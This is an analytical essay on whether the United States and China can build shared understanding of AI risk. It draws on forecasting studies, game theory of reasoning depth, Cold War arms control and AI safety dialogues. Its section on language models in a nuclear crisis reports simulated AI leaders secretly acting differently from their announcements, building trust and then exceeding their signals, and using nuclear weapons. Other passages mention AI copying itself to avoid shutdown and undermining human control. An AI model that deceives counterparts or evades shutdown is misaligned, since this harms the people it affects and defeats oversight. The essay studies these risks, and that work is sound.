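In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers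 and other researchers who knew the subject well.

The sceptics first read the main arguments for concern. Members of the two groups then debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two summarised each other's views.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
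| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited policymakers' response to AI risk, so some of the small convergence came from the news rather than the discussion. Moving the median sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, or roughly four of the warning signs in the earlier example.

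Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best tests they found was whether an evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The groups began with different assumptions about the world, which work much like priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group assumed that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

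The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much motives other than truth contributed to the disagreement. One commenter on the paper argued that the group concerned about AI risk had more to lose by changing its mind, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

The institute chose only 22 participants, and chose them because they disagreed, so the project can't show how often discussion fails. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields report more mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't and 41% that it was complicated. But the project's participants had far less reason to deceive each other than two governments would, and they still disagreed widely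 at the end.

Later work by the institute hasn't shown which side to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in an earlier, larger contest, held in 2022, were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. In a survey from April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months before, but that doesn't mean their views had moved closer together. More of the 2022 questions will be settled in 2030, and the institute hopes to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different views on existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

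Some of the disagreement was about dates and definitions. When the question covered a wider range of harms over a thousand years, the medians were only 10 points apart. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI risk, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises for this reason. If North uses "danger" to mean extinction this century and South uses it to mean serious harm at any time, they will misread each other's percentages.

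### Restraint without agreement

Two governments can agree on restraint even if they disagree about the probability that a race ends in catastrophe. Suppose the danger cost in the restraint game is that probability multiplied by a loss of 20.

| Chance of catastrophe (North, South) | Danger cost (North, South) | Confidence needed (North, South) | Can both restrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20% | 10, 4 | 20%, 50% | yes |
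| 50%, 5% | 10, 1 | 20%, none is enough | no |
| 5%, 5% | 1, 1 | none is enough | no |

In the first row, the countries disagree widely about the risk, but each country's estimate is high enough to make restraint worthwhile if that country trusts the other. If they pooled their evidence and settled on 5%, they would agree, but both would race.

North needs to be confident that South's estimate of the risk is high enough for South to hold back, but it doesn't need to know the exact estimate. South can give North that confidence without revealing much about its tests.

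Even the gap between the forecasters might not matter if the loss were large enough. To reach a danger cost of 4, a government that accepted the concerned group's 20% would need to put the loss at 20, four times the value of joint restraint. If it accepted the sceptics' 0.12%, it would need to put the loss at about 3,300, nearly 700 times the value of joint restraint. Some sceptics did take small probabilities seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

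A negotiator who spent a year raising South's estimate from 20% to North's 50% would therefore resolve a disagreement that was not stopping either country from showing restraint. The negotiator might do better to spend the year building South's trust in North.

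## How many steps of reasoning leaders take in a crisis

Much of the theory assumes that governments can follow each other's reasoning any number of steps. In the electronic mail game, for example, players who think through every message fail to coordinate on the better outcome. In experiments, most people stop after one or two steps. Leaders may go further, though it isn't obvious that this would make them safer.

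### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the usual test of reasoning depth, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Nobody has a good reason to guess above 67, because the average can't exceed 100. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 45, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. Economists call the game a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guessed which faces other readers would find prettiest.

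A player who guesses 0 usually loses, because most groups average between 20 and 35. Level-k models explain this by supposing that each player takes a fixed number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

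Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption. Their players still think that everyone else takes fewer steps than they do, but they allow for a mixture of lower levels. The share of people who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, a two-step player thinks that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and guesses 26.7.

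| Steps | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The whole group would average about 33.5, so the winning number would be about 22. Thinking further brings a player closer to that number in the cognitive hierarchy, but a player who takes three steps in the level-k model overshoots it. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as special cases of one formula, which varies how much weight players give to levels far below their own.

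### What the experiments measured

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and no more than 10% were at three or more. Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell, but the most common choice stayed about two steps below the previous round's average. So people can move towards equilibrium through experience without reasoning any more deeply.

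Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guesses and found an average depth of 1.61 steps, with a median of 1.30. They found similar figures in other kinds of games and suggest 1.5 as a reasonable prediction for a new game.

In *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used a different test, in which players were arranged in a ring and each player's payoff depended on a neighbour's choice. One player had a choice that was best whatever anyone else did. A player further round the ring can use this fact only by working out what her neighbour will conclude about his own neighbour (*Identifying high-order rationality*, University of British Columbia blog post).

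| What the player's choices showed | Share of players |
|---|---|
| She is rational | 93% |
| She also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| She also holds second-order beliefs that others are rational | 44% |
| She also holds third-order beliefs, or higher, that others are rational | 22% |

The number of steps a player takes in these experiments depends on what she expects of her opponents as well as on her ability. The winning number in Nagel's two-thirds game was about 25, so a brilliant player who understood her opponents would have looked like someone who could take only two steps. The models also assume that no player expects an opponent to think further than she does. Governments may well expect this of a rival with a reputation for cunning, and Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, devised an experiment to identify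 players who expect it of their opponents.

Even so, in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) conclude from several studies that models that assume people reason only a few steps often predict their first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. This matters for crises because leaders rarely face the same one twice.

### Do leaders think further than students?

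Senior people show little sign of reasoning more deeply in the guessing game. Camerer and colleagues estimate an average of 1.0 steps of reasoning for 20 chief executives and 0.5 for 73 members of the board of Caltech, an American science university. German students averaged 1.1, portfolio managers 2.8, Caltech students 3.0 and game theorists 3.7. Practice with this kind of problem seems to matter more than seniority.

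Leaders in a crisis face enormous stakes and have to interpret signals, and experiments suggest that these two conditions have opposite effects on how many steps of reasoning people take. In one version of the game, estimated depth was about twice as high when players competed for $4 a round instead of $1. But in unpublished data that Camerer and colleagues mention, players who had to interpret each other's signals averaged less than one step. They suspect that interpreting signals uses up working memory.

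Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, tested 509 students and 92 members of the American policy elite. They measured how well people anticipated others' responses in strategic games, then asked them about trade treaties. Better strategic reasoners were more willing to ratify, and this effect was twice as large as the effect of adding enforcement to the treaty. The policy elite showed similar patterns. This is mildly encouraging for cooperation, but people answering a survey about trade are not under threat, and all the policymakers were American.

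In a related study, more than 100 policy and business leaders bargained over how to divide a sum. According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, diplomats were more likely than the general public to reject low offers, even at a cost to themselves. They also seemed to expect this of each other, since they made fairer offers to other diplomats. So experienced people can predict their peers well without assuming that everyone is purely self-interested. Their predictions might be worse for a foreign leader whose career has taught him different habits.

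Policymakers may also trust their own judgement too much, since *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* describes experienced elites as prone to overconfidence. In the cognitive hierarchy model, every player is overconfident in a similar way, because each thinks she has reasoned further than all the others.

### Two letters from October 1962

Historical records can show how many orders of belief leaders expressed in a crisis. On 22 October 1962, as he prepared to announce a naval blockade of Cuba, President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he had not assumed that Khrushchev, or any other sane man, would deliberately start a nuclear war that no country could win. Four days later, Khrushchev wrote that however much Kennedy distrusted the Soviet leaders, he could be sure that they were of sound mind and knew that the United States would answer an attack in kind. He added that the United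 States would suffer the same fate if it attacked, and that he thought Kennedy understood this too.

Let the fact in question be that a nuclear war would ruin both countries.

| Order | What the letters support | How directly |
|---|---|---|
| First | Each leader believes it | Both say so |
| Second | Each believes that the other sees it | Both say so |
| Third | Khrushchev thinks Kennedy may doubt that the Soviet leaders see it | His reassurance implies it |

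Neither letter contains evidence of fourth-order reasoning, which would require Kennedy to have considered what Khrushchev thought Kennedy doubted. Both men may have reasoned further in private. They may also have reasoned less far than the letters suggest, since leaders write such letters to persuade and have help drafting them. Agreeing about the danger did not end the crisis, because the two leaders still disagreed about who should give way.

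### When shallow reasoning helps

Leaders who stop after two or three steps of reasoning may be able to coordinate where perfect reasoners can't. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki 2014) proved this for the electronic mail game. The players in that game need 2/3 confidence in each other, as North and South do when the danger cost is 3, so the argument applies to them too.

Suppose again that replies can go on without limit and that each message has a 10% chance of failing. The number of reasoning steps each country takes follows the cognitive hierarchy model, with an average of 1.5, and a country that takes no steps chooses restraint.

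1. A country that takes one step expects its rival to restrain. It restrains too if it knows of the danger, and races if it has heard nothing.
2. Suppose North has sent a warning and had no reply. There is a 53% chance that the warning failed, in which case South races unless it takes no steps. A two-step North thinks there is a 40% chance that South takes no steps. Its confidence in South is therefore 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.4, or 68%, just enough for restraint.
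3. A three-step North puts that chance at only 28%. Its confidence is 62%, so it races unless it gets a reply.
4. Suppose South has received the warning and replied. Even if the reply failed, North will race only if it takes three or more steps, which is uncommon. South is therefore about 90% confident or more, and restrains however deeply it thinks. Once North has the reply, it restrains too.

One warning and one reply are enough here, but no number of messages would be enough for countries that reasoned without limit. Strzalecki shows that players can still coordinate even if some of them reason without limit, as long as those players make up less than a third of the population and know that they do.

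This argument depends more on how many steps of reasoning each country thinks its rival takes than on how many either country actually takes. If each country thought its rival took exactly one step fewer than it did, the number of messages needed would rise by about one for every two extra steps, and no fixed number would be enough for every country.

The result also depends heavily on what an unthinking country does. If unthinking countries chose at random, a one-step country would be only 50% confident that its rival would show restraint. At a danger cost of 3, it would therefore race, and so would all deeper thinkers. At a danger cost of 5, where 40% confidence is enough, the same reasoning leads all of these countries to show restraint. Camerer and colleagues' model then predicts restraint from 89% of players, everyone except half of those who choose at random.

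Practice can destroy this kind of coordination. Strzalecki describes an experiment in which people played a version of the electronic mail game that limited the number of messages. At first, everyone who had seen six or more messages took the cooperative risk. As they repeated the game, they wanted to see more and more messages before taking it, until they wanted more than the limit allowed and coordination broke down. Governments that often rehearse a crisis might reason themselves out of trusting each other in the same way.

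### When it hides a rival's fear

Shallow reasoning is dangerous when a government acts to protect itself. A leader who reasons only one step assumes the rival chooses at random, so she doesn't consider that her own actions might frighten the rival.

Suppose the danger cost is 5. North reasons only one step ahead and puts the chance that South will restrain at 50%, which is enough for North to restrain. It also installs missile defences around its data centres, expecting South's behaviour to stay the same. But South sees the defences as preparation for a fight and lowers its estimate of the chance that North will restrain to 30%. South races, and North gets −2 instead of the 5 from joint restraint. If North had reasoned one step further, it could have considered how the defences would look to South before installing them.

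Kennedy made a mistake of this kind on the first day of the missile crisis. In a recorded meeting, he wondered why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba, and said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number in Turkey, which would be dangerous. His adviser McGeorge Bundy reminded him that it had. Kennedy had apparently not considered that the American missiles might alarm Moscow, but within two weeks he had secretly agreed to remove them.

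### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Some researchers now use language models to simulate crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

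The models often reasoned about what their rivals believed. One wrote that the other state might interpret its signal as weakness, which is a second-order belief about its own resolve. GPT-5.2 once suggested that Claude kept exceeding its announced intentions because Claude didn't realise how others would interpret this. That is a third-order belief, as deep as any in the two letters of 1962, but it was wrong. Payne finds that Claude built trust with small, honest moves and then deliberately exceeded its signals when the stakes rose.

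Payne does not count orders of belief, so his results don't show that the models reason more deeply than people. The models' reasoning also didn't lead to much restraint.

| Model | Average forecasting error in games without a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 64% | 14% |
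| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 79% | 7% |

The errors are on an escalation scale that reaches 1,000. Claude was the best forecaster without a deadline. It also used tactical weapons most often, though it never started an all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for concession. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

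The restraint game makes these results less surprising. A better forecast of the rival helps a country that wants to match restraint with restraint. But at a danger cost of 1, the country can use the forecast only to see when it can safely take advantage. Every contest the models played had a winner, so they may have treated the crisis as something to win.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, when Gemini was predicting a conventional attack. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the storyline.

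The simulation can't show how deeply a model would reason without prompting, because Payne's procedure required the models to assess the rival and forecast its actions before every move. Payne nevertheless calls their strategic assessments unprompted. Camerer and colleagues found that people sometimes take more steps when asked to predict what others will do. A model's choices don't reveal its depth either, because players reasoning at different depths may choose the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) criticises many existing tests for this reason and proposes games in which each depth leads to a different choice.

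A model may also repeat a pattern from its training instead of working out what its rival will do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that, up to a certain size, larger models played the guessing game at higher levels. But it found no evidence that any model changed its level as play went on, and it suggests that models recall the level that usually goes with that type of game.

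Simulated leaders also have no cities to lose and no generals who might disobey them. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only when researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. A government that used such a model as an adviser might get a more detailed account of its rival's beliefs but worse advice about what to do.

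## Experts who build shared understanding between rivals

Governments have long turned to experts for advice about dangerous technologies. These experts may know their counterparts in a rival country better than the two countries' leaders know each other, because they read the same journals and go to the same conferences. Experts on both sides sometimes agree about a danger years before their governments do.

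Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, calls such a group an epistemic community. He defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act
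2. beliefs about what causes the problems they study
3. standards for judging whether a claim is sound
4. a common policy project, presumably because they think it will make people better off

Governments consult these experts about problems they can't judge for themselves, such as the threat to the ozone layer. The experts explain how a problem works, which can change what a government thinks is in its interest. That government may then influence others.

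Haas distinguishes this kind of information from guesses about other people's intentions. In the restraint game, a physicist or computer scientist can tell North how large the danger cost is. North also needs to know how likely South is to hold back, and these experts have no special knowledge of that.

### Three steps, and the one that usually fails

Experts can bring two governments close to common knowledge of a danger only if the experts in both countries agree about it and each group then persuades its own government. Each government must also learn that the other has been persuaded.

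The last step is most often missing. Experts can show that they agree by publishing a joint statement, but they usually advise their governments in private, and a government that changes its mind may have reasons not to say so.

Suppose experts in North and South jointly announce that the danger cost is 4, but each group has only a 40% chance of persuading its own government. A persuaded government can then be at most 40% confident that its rival will hold back. It needs 50% confidence to hold back itself, so both governments race even if both believe their experts.

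Suppose each government also states publicly whether it accepts the experts' finding. A convinced government says yes 80% of the time, and an unconvinced one 20% of the time. If both say yes, North's estimate that South is convinced rises from 40% to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, and both can hold back. But such statements are cheap talk, so an unconvinced government could say yes as often as a convinced one, in which case North's estimate would stay at 40%.

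Experts who meet regularly can help rivals build shared understanding. A scientist can ask a foreign colleague how officials interpreted last year's statement, and even a vague answer may be informative.

### The treaty on missile defence

The best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two missile defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site, which left both countries open to nuclear attack. The argument for these limits was that if one country built a shield, the other would build enough missiles to get through it, so both would spend more without being safer. A shield might also tempt its owner to strike first, since it would only have to stop the missiles that survived the strike.

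Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this thinking to an American epistemic community. In his account, the experts started by persuading their own government rather than by reaching an agreement between the two sides. The American government adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation and then had to persuade the Soviet government. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. Adler also suggests that the community was made up of several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, so experts may not have to agree on everything to be effective.

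Scientists also took the argument abroad themselves. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At a meeting in India in 1964, two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued for limits on missile defence, but their Soviet colleagues were sceptical. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on the ABM Treaty and on the treaties against nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, has co-hosted a similar dialogue on AI, so the article isn't a neutral source on such meetings.

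In June 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin grew angry and answered that defense was moral and attack was immoral. His reaction is understandable, since the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and an American was now asking it not to protect its cities.

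The US government then made the argument harder to believe. In a speech that September, McNamara explained why a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, but also announced a smaller system to defend against China. Soviet officials could reasonably have wondered whether he had persuaded his own government.

The Soviet position had changed by the time arms talks opened in November 1969. The Soviet delegation said that starting a nuclear war would amount to suicide, because even a country struck first could retaliate with crushing force. This supports the view that the two governments had come to share an understanding of the danger.

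The contrary view is that Moscow signed the treaty for other reasons and never accepted mutual vulnerability. In August 1969, the US Senate had narrowly let a new missile defence programme go ahead. American technology was better, so the Soviet Union had reason to stop a race it expected to lose and spend the money on offensive missiles. After signing, it kept its defences around Moscow and went on building air defences and shelters for its leaders. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and its foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar had broken the treaty.

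These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can know that it is vulnerable without agreeing to stay that way. The delegation's statement is good evidence that Moscow knew it was vulnerable, and the shelters and radar are evidence that it hadn't agreed to remain so.

The restraint game shows why a country's motive for signing a treaty matters. A country that puts the danger at 4 and would gain 2 by racing needs to be 50% confident that its rival will hold back. The same threshold applies to a country that puts the danger at only 1 but is so far behind that it would gain just 0.5. If the second country catches up and its gain rises to 2, it will race whatever its rival does. American experts who took the treaty as proof that they had persuaded Moscow could have been badly surprised.

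The treaty partly made up for this uncertainty by forbidding either side to interfere with the satellites used to check compliance. Each government could then watch what the other built without having to know why. The United States withdrew in 2002, under officials who no longer accepted the argument McNamara had made to Kosygin. Experts may have to persuade a government again each time its leaders change.

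It is also hard to generalise from one treaty. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. A collection of successful cases wouldn't show how often experts agree but are ignored.

### Locks for a rival's warheads

Experts can also make a rival safer by telling it how to avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. The American defence official John McNaughton described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Americans stood to gain from Soviet locks because a Soviet officer who fired a warhead without permission could have destroyed an American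 city.

The two governments made this shared interest explicit in a 1971 agreement. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. This came closer to the missing third step than a scientific paper could, because each government told the other that it took the danger seriously.

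The Clinton administration, however, decided against giving the locks to China, partly because the technology might reveal too much about American weapons. A country that receives a lock may also fear that the supplier has hidden a way to disable its weapons. It is easier to share the general idea and let the rival's engineers design their own locks.

A method that made advanced AI easier to control would also reduce the danger that gives countries a reason not to race. Nuclear locks did not raise this problem, because they reduced the risk of an accident but left a deliberate nuclear war as ruinous as before. In the restraint game, if shared methods cut the danger cost from 4 to 1, two countries that would have raced anyway get 4 each instead of 1. Two countries that would have held back now race, and get 4 each instead of 5. With these numbers, sharing is worthwhile if there is more than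 a 25% chance that the countries would otherwise have raced.

### Scientists against loss of control

The most prominent attempt to build an epistemic community around AI risk is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

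| Meeting | Main points of the statement |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Ban AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Treat safety as a global public good, prepare jointly for emergencies and study verification |
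| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine human control, so set red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Work together against cyberattacks and biological attacks by people using AI |

The signatories aren't all academics. The head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the Beijing statement. An Anthropic researcher and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Venice.

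The scientists meet most of Haas's definition, since they share values, some beliefs about causes and a policy project. In their first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. It is less clear whether they share standards for judging how likely a catastrophe is, since well-informed forecasters have argued about that likelihood for weeks without agreeing.

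The London statement moved away from loss of control. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reprints the text, which warns that people with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. The two governments may find this emphasis easier to accept, because neither has to admit fearing its own AI or the other's. But they could do much of what the statement calls for, such as protecting power grids and controlling access to the most dangerous models, without slowing the race between them.

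### Talks outside government

Diplomats use "Track Two" to mean unofficial talks between experts, and "Track 1.5" to mean talks that mix experts with officials. By late 2026, several of these talks covered AI.

| American side | Chinese side | What they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | Tsinghua University | AI and international security |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | China-U.S. Green Fund | The digital economy, including AI |
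| Asia Society | The Communist Party's International Department | US-China relations, including AI |

Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had met 14 times since October 2019 (Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026)). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest rather than mutual trust has sustained these talks. The digital economy group held its eighth round in October 2025 and published joint recommendations (the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025)). About 40 people, including Chinese officials, attended the third round of the Asia Society's dialogue in August 2026 (Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026)).

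Smaller groups travel too. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. Kelly, a former member of the White House's National Security Council staff, presented a method for spotting its early signs, adapted from how intelligence agencies watch for crises. A common list of such signs could help the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. The three concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they don't report what Chinese officials told them.

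Most of these talks are private. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several of them in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly when they don't need to reach a public consensus (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). This makes private talks better for finding out what a rival's officials really think, but what the experts learn reaches only the people they brief.

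### Did governments listen?

The clearest evidence that governments use these channels concerns military talks, not AI. China cut off direct talks with the American military in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that her side floated ideas for resuming them in Track Two meetings, then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Beran was describing her own work, so her account is probably reliable, but it is an example of a government using experts to convey its ideas rather than experts changing the government's mind.

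For AI, the best candidate for an agreement that experts helped bring about is the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, says years of quiet dialogue made it possible. The Brookings and Tsinghua group had endorsed the same principle. Sullivan, who oversaw the official negotiations, calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. The experts probably helped, but the agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether the governments would have reached it without them.

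Some evidence suggests that the scientists' fears reached Beijing. The organisers of the dialogues report that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the 2024 red lines, though this may have been politeness. There is stronger evidence in AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, which reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly in July that self-improving AI could escape control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces a new Chinese AI safety association to a small group of scientists who began worrying in the late 2010s. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in 2026, though he may have used the phrase without sharing the scientists' fears.

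There is less evidence from Washington. None of the five scientific dialogues took place in the United States, and the organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials but not with senior American ones. Former officials such as Kelly have contacts in Washington, but it is hard to tell whether they changed anyone's mind.

### Whose experts are they?

Chan's *China is scared of AI* gives the strongest reason to think that the Chinese scientists are unrepresentative. He argues that China's leaders and AI founders worry less about human extinction than their American counterparts do, think self-improving AI is still a long way off, and are more concerned about political and social instability. An American official who assumed Xi shared Yao's views would overestimate China's alarm. Governments' priorities also differ from those of other groups outside China. In consultations for a United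 Nations meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

This is a serious objection to treating the statements as evidence of what governments believe. But it doesn't show that the scientists are wrong about the danger, and experts who already agreed with their governments would not need to persuade them.

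Experts may also come to serve whoever pays or promotes them. The forum that organises the scientific dialogues takes no money from AI companies, but some of the signatories work for them. Companies could gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, and scientists could gain from larger budgets for safety research. Experts without such motives can also agree and be wrong. Haas acknowledges that shared understandings may have serious unintended consequences and cites work on the "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief before the First World War that attack had the advantage.

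A rival may also suspect that foreign experts are speaking for their state. For example, North might think there is a 50% chance that South's tests have revealed a serious danger. Independent experts from South would warn of danger only if the tests revealed it, while experts under orders would warn either way. If North thinks there is a 20% chance that the experts are under orders, their warning raises its estimate of the chance of danger to 83%. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that they are under orders, the estimate rises only to 56%.

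But closeness to the state can also be useful, and Washington needs contact with both independent experts and those who speak with the Communist Party's approval. An independent scientist may be a reliable guide to the danger but know little about the cabinet. Someone who speaks with the Party's approval is less reliable about the danger, but may show what Beijing wants Washington to believe, and perhaps what Beijing itself believes.

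The suspicion is mutual. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that talks about AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight could help Washington judge whether Beijing is alarmed, but a Chinese security official who read this might decide to tell the Americans less.

Politics may be a bigger problem than any of these. Haas reports that in one case in his special issue, the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. AI is much closer to political conflict now than it was in 2019, when the Brookings and Tsinghua experts first met.

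## What Washington and Beijing know of each other's fear of losing control of AI

Experts can report what their foreign colleagues fear, but a government deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its rival's leaders fear. For the United States and China, the public evidence comes mostly from speeches and from interviews with former American officials. Like the letters Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged in 1962, this evidence can be sorted by order of belief. The belief in question is that people could lose control of advanced AI, with disastrous results.

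### Geneva, 2024

When American and Chinese leaders met in Woodside, California, in 2023, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. Four people who attended the follow-up talks in Geneva the next year told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned the conversation to American export controls. This account may mainly reflect the American view of the talks.

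Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, so they found loss of control rather abstract, and that they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The first explanation is a second-order belief, about whether Beijing sees the danger, while the second is closer to third-order because it concerns whether Beijing thinks the American fear is sincere.

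The two explanations call for different policies. Better evidence might change Chinese officials' minds if they found the danger abstract, but further warnings from Washington could make them more suspicious if they thought the Americans were using it as a pretext.

### What officials have said since

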